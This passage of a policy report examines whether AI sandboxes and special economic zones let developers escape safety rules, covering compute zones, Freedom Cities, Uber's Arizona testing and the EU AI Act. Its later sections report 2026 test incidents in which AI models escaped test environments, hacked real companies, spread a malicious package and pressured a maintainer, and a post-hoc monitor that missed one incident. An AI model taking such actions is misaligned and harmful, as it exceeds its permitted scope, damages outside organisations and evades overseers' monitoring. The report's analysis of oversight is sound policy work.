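Some companies move to another jurisdiction to run their trials. Davis had planned to start a klotho trial in Próspera in early 2025, but later said it would take place in the Bahamas, which had passed a law on longevity treatments. In 2016, Rational Vaccines took 20 people with herpes to St Kitts to test an experimental vaccine. Three had bad reactions and sued two years later. These moves fit the escape hypothesis, since the companies were looking for places that would let them proceed rather than a regulator that wanted to learn from them.

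Próspera's model has nevertheless influenced the law elsewhere. In May 2025 Montana passed a law that lets clinics offer drugs that have completed only phase 1 trials, and Anzinger helped create that law. Montana's legislators did not have peer-reviewed results from Minicircle's trial, because the company had not published any.

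## Which rules do zones built or proposed for AI relax?

Próspera's lighter rules apply mainly to the products that companies sell. Most zones planned for AI would instead relax the rules on building data centres. In principle, a zone could ease five kinds of rule for an AI company:

- permits for land, power and environmental effects
- taxes
- rules on storing data or sending it abroad
- rules on AI products and where people may use them
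- duties on model developers, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, reporting accidents and protecting it from theft

Relief from developers' duties would matter most for frontier safety, but faster permits are what AI companies have mainly asked for.

### Faster permits in return for security

In early 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the US government would speed up the construction of data centres that use at least 5 gigawatts, as much as several nuclear power plants produce. In return, AI companies would protect their models against theft by foreign states.

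Under ordinary permitting, a new US transmission line takes ten years on average, and more than 70% of energy projects waiting to join the grid withdraw because of the delays, according to rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the proposal. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) also requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they fund it or approve it on federal land, and opponents can sue over the study.

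The institute wants the president to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government steer industry for national defence. Data centres in the zones would get priority for turbines and transformers, and new kinds of power plant would get federal loans. Some projects could skip NEPA review or receive a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act. The institute acknowledges that using the Defense Production Act to avoid NEPA would break with current practice.

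Its figures suggest that companies should value speed far more than cheap power. Building a data centre cost about $11,250 a year, spread over four years, for each H100, a widely used AI chip. The electricity to run the chip cost about $552 a year, so a 10% cut in the electricity price would save $55 a year per chip. Leaving the chip idle for a month while waiting for a grid connection would waste about $940.

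To get this help, companies would have to follow security standards including:

- *CMMC Level 3*, a Defense Department certification for contractors facing highly sophisticated attackers
- the "optimal" level of the US cybersecurity agency's *Zero Trust* model, which limits users to the data they need and monitors access automatically
- *FedRAMP High*, a baseline for cloud services that hold very sensitive unclassified data
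- the *Secure Software Development Framework* from NIST, the federal standards agency
- NIST's AI supplement to that framework
- *SP 800-171*, for protecting sensitive government information that is not classified
- *FIPS 140-3*, for hardware that protects sensitive data

The institute doesn't think these standards would stop the best attackers. It wants intelligence agencies to help screen staff, track shipments of equipment and attack the data centres to find their weaknesses.

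The main argument for the trade is that developers are racing one another, so a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind. The public has a strong interest in that spending because a thief can run a stolen model for a small fraction of what it cost to train. Faster permits would make the spending worthwhile for the company too. This argument is sound, but the conditions only protect the model from theft. The listed standards would not require a developer to check whether its model can help someone build a weapon, or to report an accident.

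Enforcement would also be difficult once a data centre was running, since no government is likely to shut a five-gigawatt site over a failed audit. Subsidies give the government more control. The institute points to the CHIPS Act, which lets the Commerce Department take back subsidies from chipmakers that break the conditions attached to them.

The bargain also weakens if companies can get fast permits anywhere, because they then have less reason to accept security conditions in a zone. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres, with some security requirements that the institute considered too weak. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and issued one that speeds up permits for large data centres but omits those requirements. In early December 2026 he signed a law to speed up federal environmental reviews, according to Planetizen's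 *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews* (2026).

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes an EU regulation that would require member states to set up Special Compute Zones with common rules on data centres, energy and security. Common rules could stop countries from weakening security conditions to attract data centres.

### OpenAI's proposal, Britain's zones and the local objection

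In November 2024 OpenAI proposed "AI economic zones", in which state and federal governments would approve data centres and their power supplies faster. The zones would not change any rule on testing or releasing a model.

Britain's AI Growth Zones do not change the rules on AI products or models. The government announced the zones in January 2025, starting with Culham in Oxfordshire. Companies building data centres there still need planning permission, but they get help with it and faster grid connections. Zones in some areas with spare power are also due to receive cheaper electricity. The zones are separate from the AI Growth Lab, the government's proposed sandbox.

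The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, opposes such zones. Its *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* compares them to earlier enterprise zones, which gave companies tax breaks for investing in a particular area. It argues that those zones lacked ways for the community to hold companies to account, and that residents rarely benefited. In many places, a data centre that meets the zoning criteria gets approval automatically. The institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits* recommends that local governments instead require a special permit for each data centre, so that they can attach conditions.

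AI Now's evidence comes from tax zones, and a zone that only speeds up permits might work differently. The World Bank's finding that tax breaks did little for zone growth supports AI Now's doubts about subsidies. AI Now's concern about accountability applies most clearly to one part of the Special Compute Zones plan. The Institute for Progress suggests using secrecy rules to keep some environmental studies from the public, which would also make it harder for opponents to challenge projects in court. Protecting a model from theft does not require hiding how much water its data centre uses. The government might also override local zoning, which could leave residents with little say over a huge power plant and data centre next door.

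### Freedom Cities

In March 2023 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, proposed up to ten new "Freedom Cities" on federal land. Supporters have since turned this into a plan for something close to charter cities inside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *‘Freedom Cities’ Push on Public Land Gains Viability Under Trump* (2025) reports that a draft bill by Tom W. Bell, a law professor at Chapman University, would exempt the cities from nearly all federal environmental, healthcare and labour laws and from the tax code. Employers there might not have to pay the federal minimum wage, for example. According to Dwell's *“Freedom Cities” Won’t Solve the Housing Crisis*, a board from the Commerce, Treasury and Interior departments would choose the developers and decide which federal rules to waive or modify.

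*Unregulated tech tests* (Weiß) describes three legal routes to creating "freedom cities" proposed by the Freedom Cities Coalition, a lobby group with ties to Próspera. The president could create the cities by executive order, but an order can't repeal a statute, and the next president could revoke it. States could agree on a shared zone through an interstate compact, which Congress would approve. The strongest option is a federal enclave, in which Congress would create a separate legal regime for the land.

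Bell bases the enclave on the Constitution's property clause, which lets Congress make rules for federal land. The federal government would share title to the land with companies and residents, and states would have almost as little power there as on a military base. Andrew Mergen, who teaches environmental law at Harvard, told Bloomberg that this would go far beyond earlier exemptions but be within Congress's authority.

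The American Enterprise Institute (2025), another think tank, has identified 520 square miles of federal land for twenty cities and argues that a 1976 law already allows the government to sell it. Land that the government sells outright would normally come under state law like other private land, so a sale alone would provide a site without exempting it from any rules. Bloomberg adds that large transfers need an act of Congress.

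AI features in these plans mostly as a user of electricity. *Freedom Cities* (Lutter 2025) proposes limiting safety reviews of small nuclear reactors to 12 to 18 months, partly to supply AI data centres. Agency heads could also waive their agencies' rules inside the cities, and a White House task force would track the results so that they could inform wider reform. But an earlier City Journal article by Lutter and Nick Allen of the Frontier Foundation named regulatory arbitrage as one of two ways the cities could attract businesses and residents. A plan's own backers seldom support the escape hypothesis so directly, although Lutter and Allen also promised to keep "core protections".

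The Freedom Cities plan has made little progress. In February 2026 no bill before Congress mentioned the cities, according to *Despite some outside activity, Trump hasn’t moved to advance ‘freedom cities’* (Headley, 2026), and the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the promise "Stalled". By June, supporters wanted the first sites announced on 4 July. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *History suggests there won’t be enough political will for ‘freedom cities’* (2026), two historians doubt that political support would last long enough to build the cities. They point out that the Roosevelt administration planned 100 model towns in the 1930s but built only three, where each home cost about ten times as much as a private one. Private developers would need less public money than those towns did, but Freedom Cities would still need federal land and lasting legal exemptions.

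### Zones that change the rules for AI products and data

The United Arab Emirates and China have gone further than the United States in changing rules for finished products. The UAE's Regulations Lab has offered temporary licences for testing new technologies, including AI, since January 2019, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A 2018 federal law lets the cabinet license a project before any law covers it, so a company can start a trial that might otherwise have no legal basis. The Lab is a national sandbox rather than a zone. It aims to use the results to write new laws, but the IAPP does not name any that resulted from a test.

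Shenzhen has had the power to make its own regulations since 1992, and these can depart from national law inside the special economic zone. Its AI regulations, in force since November 2022, allow trials of low-risk AI products that have no national or local standard yet, as long as the products meet international standards. National traffic law assumed that every car had a driver, but separate Shenzhen rules, also from 2022, let fully driverless cars use roads that the city designates and make the owner or manager responsible for accidents when there is no driver. Pudong, a district of Shanghai, adopted its own rules for driverless cars in 2023.

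China also relaxes data rules in its free-trade zones. Since March 2024, each zone has been able to list the types of data that need official clearance before leaving the country. Companies in the zone can send any data not on the list abroad without the security assessment or standard contract that might apply elsewhere. This could help an AI company that wants to combine data from several countries, but it doesn't change what the company must do before releasing a model.

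Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, is more radical. It would let some data centres in the kingdom operate under the law of a foreign country, much as an embassy does. The effect would depend on which country's law applied, and that law could impose strict duties. Some zones add rules instead. In 2023, Dubai's financial free zone introduced extra duties for companies that use autonomous systems to process personal data, including a duty to tell people about that use.

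### Does any zone exempt a frontier developer from safety duties?

None of the published laws behind these zones exempts a frontier developer from a duty to test, report on or secure its models.

| Zone or programme | What it eases | Status in late 2026 | Effect on developers' safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Compute Zones, US | Permits and power | Proposal | Would add security conditions |
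| AI economic zones, US | Permits and power | OpenAI proposal | None |
| AI Growth Zones, Britain | Planning, grid access, some electricity prices | Government policy, with sites named | None |
| Freedom Cities, US | Most federal regulation, tax and state law | Draft bill, not in Congress as of February 2026 | Could remove state duties |
| Regulations Lab, UAE | Licensing of new technologies | Running since 2019 | None published |
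| Shenzhen, China | Trials of low-risk AI, driverless cars | In force since 2022 | None |
| Free-trade zones, China | Data exports | Allowed since 2024 | None |

Several of these places have few rules on AI for a zone to relax. Britain has no general statute on frontier models, and the UAE has relied mostly on guidelines and rules for particular industries. A developer that moves to Abu Dhabi may face fewer duties because the UAE has not imposed them, rather than because a zone has lifted them.

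Zones have limited power over the duties that do exist. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and it requires providers of the most capable models to protect them from attack, among other duties. A zone in Dubai can't remove these duties, and neither can a member state, because EU regulations override national law. A company could avoid them only by not offering its model in the EU.

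In China, national rules from 2023 require a security assessment for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Shenzhen's AI regulations, which took effect nine months earlier, contain no exemption from such an assessment. The city's unusual powers might allow it to add one, but the central government would be unlikely to accept it on a subject as sensitive as public opinion.

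Published laws don't fully show which rules these zones relax. The Regulations Lab sets terms for each licence. The US Department of Energy has chosen four of its own sites for AI data centres, and many of the conditions will be in the leases. A licence or lease could include a promise not to enforce a duty, or an extra security requirement, that outsiders don't know about.

The Freedom Cities proposal is the most likely to create an exemption. Under the draft bill, state law "shall be preempted within the boundaries" of a city, according to Richards (2025), writing in a local activist paper that opposes the plan. That could override California's SB 53, including its reporting duties. A developer that only rented a data centre in a Freedom City in Nevada would probably still have to follow SB 53, because the company itself would be outside the boundary.

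The answer is less clear for the Presidio, a former army base in San Francisco, the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. In *Build the Presidio Freedom City*, Lutter and Mason (2025) propose that Congress make the site a Freedom City and override state and local restrictions on construction and emerging technologies. A developer could then move its headquarters a few miles to the Presidio and argue that SB 53 no longer applied. California could reply that the company still served people in the rest of the state, and a court would have to decide. Supporters do not seem to have intended this. Lutter and Mason's main example is biotechnology, and the federal laws that Richards lists from the draft concern tax, the environment, labour and healthcare.

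## Do developers move risky activity to places with lighter rules?

A frontier developer would move to the Presidio, or to any other place with lighter rules, only if the move paid for itself. Over a given period, that requires:

C > M + L

C is the compliance cost the developer avoids, including the cost of any delay the rules cause. M is the cost of moving. L is the profit the developer loses from customers it can no longer serve.

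Suppose a developer tests its models in a strict country, where the rules cost it $40 million a year in staff, audits and lost time. Moving its test team and equipment abroad would cost $50 million once and could save it $120 million over three years. The developer also earns $400 million a year in profit from customers in the strict country. These numbers are invented, but whether moving would save money depends more on what triggers the rules than on the exact amounts.

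| What triggers the rule | Developer's response | C ($m) | M ($m) | L ($m) | Gain over three years ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in the country | Move the tests, keep selling there | 120 | 50 | 0 | +70 |
| Selling in the country | Move the tests, keep selling there | 0 | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| Selling in the country | Stop selling there | 120 | 0 | 1,200 | −1,080 |

The developer gains $70 million by moving its tests if the rule applies to testing. If the rule applies to selling, moving the tests saves nothing, and leaving the market costs ten times what it saves. Leaving would be profitable only if the developer earned less than $40 million a year in that market, which is more likely for a single new product than for its whole business.

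A developer could rent computing power abroad without relocating any researchers, so M can be very small for some tests. It could also stay and ignore the rule, which is to its advantage if the regulator rarely enforces it.

### Rules that follow the customer and rules that follow the place

Developers can use a zone to avoid only those rules that depend on where an activity happens, so they must still follow rules that depend on where their customers are.

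The EU's AI Act applies mostly based on where the customers are, since it binds anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Article 2 also covers companies abroad if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. Governing training and laboratory tests directly would therefore require other rules, which would probably apply based on where the work happens, and a zone could undercut those by offering lighter ones.

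*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act applies to internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own model before or without releasing it. One argument that it applies is that the Act covers systems a provider puts into service for its "own use in the Union". On that wording, the Act would more clearly cover an unreleased system running in a Paris office than the same system in San Francisco. The main argument against is that the Act has exemptions for research, and developers use their unreleased models partly to do research.

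California's SB 53 is clearer. It requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, as Pistillo points out, so the duty applies even to models that never have a customer. The duty falls on the developer, not on a particular data centre, so escaping it would probably mean moving the company.

A customer rule can also cover what happened before the sale. A government can keep a model off its market unless the developer shows how it tested and secured the model during development, much as drug regulators can reject data from a trial in Próspera. Such a rule removes much of the gain from moving the tests, but it doesn't help with a model that the developer never intends to sell.

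The EU is now finding out how early in development its AI Act applies. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the resulting inquiries as the first test of the Act's enforcement. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, and that some argue its research exemption protects the companies. The Commission could reply that a test that breaks into real companies is no longer laboratory research, although the developers had not planned the break-ins.

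On 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. If the Commission proves to have authority over these incidents, developers that sell in Europe will have less to gain from testing elsewhere.

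### Uber's move from California to Arizona

Self-driving cars provide a clearer case than AI models, because a test car has to use roads in a particular jurisdiction. In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California demanded. California defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". Uber argued that the rule did not cover its cars because they needed constant monitoring, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*.

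On 21 December 2016, California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 Uber self-driving cars. It said it had issued them improperly because the cars were not marked as test vehicles (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). Uber put its cars on trucks to Arizona the next morning, according to Fortune (2016).

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had invited Uber, saying that the state welcomed its cars "with open arms and wide open roads". The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that "there are no special permits or licensing required" and hoped that more companies would follow. Arizona was competing for the tests mainly on its lack of rules.

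The permit that Uber refused cost only $150, according to Jalopnik's *Arizona's Governor Allowed Uber To Test Autonomous Cars In 2016*. Its requirements mattered more than the fee. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, companies had to train their operators, complete earlier tests in controlled conditions, report crashes, and report each year how often a person or the system had switched off the automation. They also couldn't charge passengers. In the formula, C was much larger than the fee, M was the price of some trucks, and L was close to zero because the test cars had hardly any paying customers.

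Uber's exit was only partial. In August 2016, four months before the dispute, the company was already preparing to test in Arizona, according to an email obtained by 12 News, a Phoenix television station. KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?* reports that in March 2017 Uber accepted California's rules and received a permit for two cars and 48 backup drivers. A year later it was testing in San Francisco, Pittsburgh, Toronto and Tempe, a city next to Phoenix. The dispute may have sped up an expansion that Uber had already planned. Still, Uber's Tempe operation became large, with 40 test cars and 254 operators.

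### How Elaine Herzberg died

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, outside a crosswalk, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined a collision was imminent. But Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to take over. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

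The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before the crash. The car was still travelling at 39 mph when it struck Herzberg. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Managers rarely checked the in-car video of operators, but they still caught 18 breaking the company's phone policy in less than a year.

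The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by the Arizona Department of Transportation.

### What the crash shows about light rules

Arizona's light rules contributed to the crash, but California's might not have prevented it. California required trained operators who actively monitored the car, but Uber had trained this operator, and its own policy already banned phones. The permit conditions the NTSB describes did not require a second person in the car. Uber also held a California permit at the time of the crash, so it was testing under both sets of rules.

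A more specific requirement might have helped. The investigators recommended that Arizona make every developer submit a plan for managing inattentive operators and have experts review it before testing began. If a reviewer had asked Uber how it would notice an operator watching television, they might have learned that almost nobody looked at the video of its operators. Pennsylvania now asks for such measures, and above 25 mph it also requires either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. It introduced this guidance only after the crash, so Uber's earlier tests in Pittsburgh had similarly light oversight.

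One death also can't show whether testing was more dangerous in Arizona than elsewhere. That comparison requires accident rates per mile for similar technology on similar roads. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had measured how well the different state rules worked. It warned that even California's requirement to report disengagements might lead a developer to set its system to keep driving in riskier situations, so that it has fewer to report.

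The case is stronger evidence about regulatory learning. Uber submitted no application or statement to Arizona's transport department before or during its tests, so the state had allowed them without asking for any results. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB reported in November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had. Pennsylvania learned more from the crash than Arizona did. Its officials told investigators that the crash, and how Uber had run its tests, significantly influenced their new guidance.

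### Companies that accepted strict rules

Most developers of self-driving cars did not respond to California's rules as Uber did. By January 2019 the state had approved 62 permits for tests with an operator in the car. In Pennsylvania, where the permit was voluntary, all six companies testing there applied for one, and the state asked each for more information before approving its application. Pennsylvania officials believed that companies wanted the permit as a stamp of approval.

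The simple formula leaves out the benefits of compliance, which can help a company win customers, investors or insurance and so reduce the amount it would save by leaving. California also had engineers and company headquarters that Arizona couldn't easily match.

A company can stay in a strict state and still run its riskiest tests elsewhere. Waymo, Google's sister company, held California's only permit for testing with nobody in the car. It had not begun those tests when the NTSB published its report, although it had been running driverless cars near Phoenix since 2017.

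Companies sometimes apply strict rules even to customers the rules don't cover, because one version of a product is cheaper than two. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the rules come from the EU. The effect could work well for frontier models' safety tests, because a developer that has tested a model to satisfy European law has no reason to repeat or discard the work for customers elsewhere.

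### AI products withheld from Europe

AI companies have also responded to a market's rules by keeping products out of it. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its forthcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable.

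Both disputes were mainly about personal data, so they are weak evidence of how developers would respond to a safety rule. They do show that a company may withdraw when one product, or a few months of sales, is at stake, though neither company stopped doing business in Europe.

Withholding a product from a strict market protects people there from only some of its risks, because customers elsewhere still use it. A criminal in any country can harm Europeans with a model that helps attack computer networks. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, someone can also copy them into Europe.

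### Shopping among European sandboxes

Companies could also look for lighter treatment among the EU's national sandboxes, which Deirdre Ahern of Trinity College Dublin calls "sandbox arbitrage". *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) starts from how much the Act leaves to national governments, which decide how to staff their sandboxes and can interpret unclear duties differently. Governments also have a reason to compete, because a popular sandbox can attract AI businesses.

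A company could therefore apply wherever it expected the least scrutiny. Ahern suggests that an authority might attract applicants because it had a reputation for being "pro-tech", or because it knew too little to challenge them. If companies then received conflicting advice on the same duty, the Act would in practice apply differently in different countries. National data protection authorities already apply the same EU regulation unevenly.

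The Act partly addresses this problem. The Commission's common rules are meant to ensure that all member states recognise participation in a sandbox and give it the same legal effect. The AI Board is supposed to help sandboxes share information. Ahern also proposes making exit reports available centrally, so that authorities can see how their counterparts handled similar products.

Mutual recognition limits shopping for lenient regulators only if countries' standards are similar. If every country has to accept a report from the most lenient sandbox, that sandbox becomes more attractive. The common rules therefore need to cover how authorities examine a product, as well as how companies apply and what paperwork they receive. Companies may also have good reasons to choose a foreign sandbox, such as faster answers or better technical staff, and competition on speed and expertise could improve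 the service.

Developers would gain little by choosing a lenient EU sandbox, because it can't waive the Act's duties or certify that a product complies. Ahern expects some large companies to avoid sandboxes and rely on their own tests or private advisers. A lenient sandbox would be worth more if it could grant waivers, which the Council's new recommendation allows sandboxes outside the Act to do.

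Sandbox shopping has so far been predicted, not observed. Ahern found in June 2025 that only Spain had an AI Act sandbox running, while 16 of the 27 member states had published no detailed plans. Spain received 44 applications for its 12 places, but companies had no other AI Act sandbox to choose from. When other countries open theirs, authorities could look for shopping by recording where applicants do business and whether another country has already turned them down.

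Frontier developers would have less opportunity than other companies to choose a sandbox with lighter rules, because the AI Office supervises most products built on their own models and plans only one sandbox.

### Where frontier developers train and test

No frontier developer is known to have moved its training or testing to another country to escape a safety rule. That is weak evidence that developers wouldn't do it, because until recently they had few rules to escape. When xAI chose Memphis, Tennessee, for its data centre and OpenAI's partners began building in Abilene, Texas, no US state had a frontier safety law in force. Access to power and construction speed explain those choices better than safety rules do.

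SB 53 has since imposed duties that developers in California might want to avoid, but OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco nearly a year after those duties began. This suggests that publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents are not burdensome enough to justify leaving. A rule that delayed training by six months might lead developers to move, since falling that far behind rivals could cost them far more than moving would.

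Release decisions are easier to observe, and they fit the distinction between the two kinds of rule. Developers can release an online model in many countries on the same day from the same data centres. When they have treated Europe differently, they have delayed or withheld a product there, because moving their offices would not have changed the rules for serving European customers.

A US developer may not need to move to keep internal deployment outside European rules. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to Pistillo, and Anthropic's staff used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during its training. If the Act doesn't cover internal use, Europe's safety duties begin only after this period. Some of the most serious concerns arise during internal use, because developers increasingly use their best models to help build the next ones.

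A government that wanted to regulate this period would have to decide whether to tie its rule to the data centre, the company or the researchers. A rule tied to the data centre would be the easiest to avoid, since a developer can rent computers in another country. One tied to the company or its researchers would be harder to avoid, because moving hundreds of specialists and their families takes a long time.

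## Can a sandbox or zone contain a frontier model and reveal its dangers?

Financial regulators can let firms test products on the public because they can keep each test small and have any losses repaid. A frontier model differs from a savings app or a money-transfer service in four ways that matter for such a test.

| | Fintech trial | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Capped in the test plan | Can be capped, but one user can harm many people |
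| Breadth of uses | One product, usually one task | Almost any task involving text, code or computers |
| Where harm falls | Mostly on customers in the test | Often on people outside it |
| Undoing the test | Refund customers, close the product | Impossible once copies of the model are public |

In a fintech trial, limiting the number of customers can also limit the losses. If 500 customers can each lose at most £2,000, their total losses can't exceed £1 million. A developer could also limit a frontier model to 500 users, but if one of them used it to attack a hospital's network, the damage could far exceed what that user paid for access.

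A regulator can also list most of the ways a savings app might go wrong, but nobody can do that for a general model. Good results in one use don't carry over to another. A trial showing that a model summarises contracts accurately provides no information about whether it would help someone make a weapon.

A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it, although it can't take back what users have already learned or done. If the developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, anyone with a copy can keep using the model. Even a successful withdrawal may not help for long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a government discovered a dangerous ability during a six-month trial,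 the same ability might therefore soon appear in a model that nobody could withdraw. AISI cautions that the gap can't be used to predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in cyber ability.

### Models that reached real systems during tests

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In the first incident to become public, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the hidden answers to their test, according to The Next Web. Meta confirmed that its AI had hacked another company during testing, as CNN reported in August, and Google confirmed break-ins at three companies by its Gemini model, as The Indian Express reported in September.

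Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a particularly detailed account of four incidents, all in exercises that the same outside partner built. In each exercise, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

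Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into unrelated organisations' accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also attacked outsiders. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It published a malicious package in a public software library, fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

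In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. Researchers then reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty setup. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

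AISI had an incident of its own. According to its *Incident Report*, staff deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. The worst was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

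The activity lasted from 25 July until 28 July, when security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI had no system dedicated to watching the test as it ran, so the agents had been active for up to three days.

All of Anthropic's and AISI's tests ran without the developers' usual cyber safeguards, because the testers wanted to find the most the models could do. A fintech trial, by contrast, is a smaller and better protected version of the eventual launch. A test of a dangerous ability can be riskier than the finished product. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it has studied in depth.

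### Why a legal boundary would not have stopped them

If Anthropic had run its tests under an agreement like Doctronic's in Utah, the agreement would have limited where the model could operate and settled who paid for any damage. But Anthropic already intended to keep the model off the internet, and a clause requiring that would not have closed the connection. Laws against breaking into computers also applied throughout the tests.

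Running the tests in a special economic zone would not have helped either, since network traffic crosses the zone's border. It could have made matters worse for the victims, who might have had to seek compensation from a company in an unfamiliar jurisdiction.

The law could have helped indirectly. A regulator could require an independent check of the network before a test begins, or live monitoring with the power to cut the connection. Such rules would add duties for developers, whereas a waiver sandbox removes them.

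A regulator would also need enough expertise to know when its rules had become outdated. AISI accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. AISI employs specialists in this kind of test, so a small sandbox office that mostly handles medical or financial products would probably do worse.

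Monitoring can fail as well. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. But a set that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A regulator who supervised a test by reading its transcripts could make the same mistake.

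### The dispute over the AI Act's research exemption

The European Commission is trying to determine whether the AI Act covers tests like these. The Commission gained its full enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office judged those documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, Constantin reported in October.

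On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control and related technical developments. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the panel that the AI Office had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world, asking among other things whether they run models in environments the models can't break out of. The Commission has also asked whether the summer's attacks hit organisations in the EU, according to Stanciuc, and its decision on formal investigations could slip to January 2027.

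The companies can cite the research exemption. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. Anthropic's tests don't fit this definition well because the company intended them to stay inside a simulation, even though they reached real companies. In October, legal experts who doubted the Act's reach also stressed that the incidents happened during tests.

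The Commission's better argument rests on the separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include risks from a model's development. If the exemption covered all development, that part of the duty would have little effect. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

This argument is strongest for models that a company later sells in the EU, because selling them makes the company a provider under the Act. It is much weaker for an internal research model like Anthropic's. The exemption would also be harder to claim if a model was already on sale when it was tested.

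*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that testing in the United States would not by itself put the companies outside the Act's scope.

If the exemption covers these tests, the Act imposes no duties on them for a sandbox to ease, so developers have little reason to involve a regulator. If it doesn't cover them, developers may want a sandbox's protection from fines, but the AI Office's planned sandbox would cover finished systems rather than the models themselves.

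### Looking for a harm that occurs once in a million uses

Even a perfectly contained trial might not reveal a rare danger. Suppose a model causes serious harm once in every million uses. By the 3/n rule from the Utah pilot, a trial would need 3 million uses without serious harm to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was no higher than that. The chance of seeing the harm at least once in n uses is:

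1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

| Uses in the trial | Chance of seeing the harm at least once |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

A trial with 500 people who each used the model ten times a day would take 600 days to reach 3 million uses. A service handling 100 million requests a day would pass that number in under an hour, and a harm that occurs once in a million uses would happen about 100 times a day. Whether the public could tolerate that depends on the harm, since a hundred wrong restaurant bookings would be a nuisance but even one successful attack on a power grid could be a disaster.

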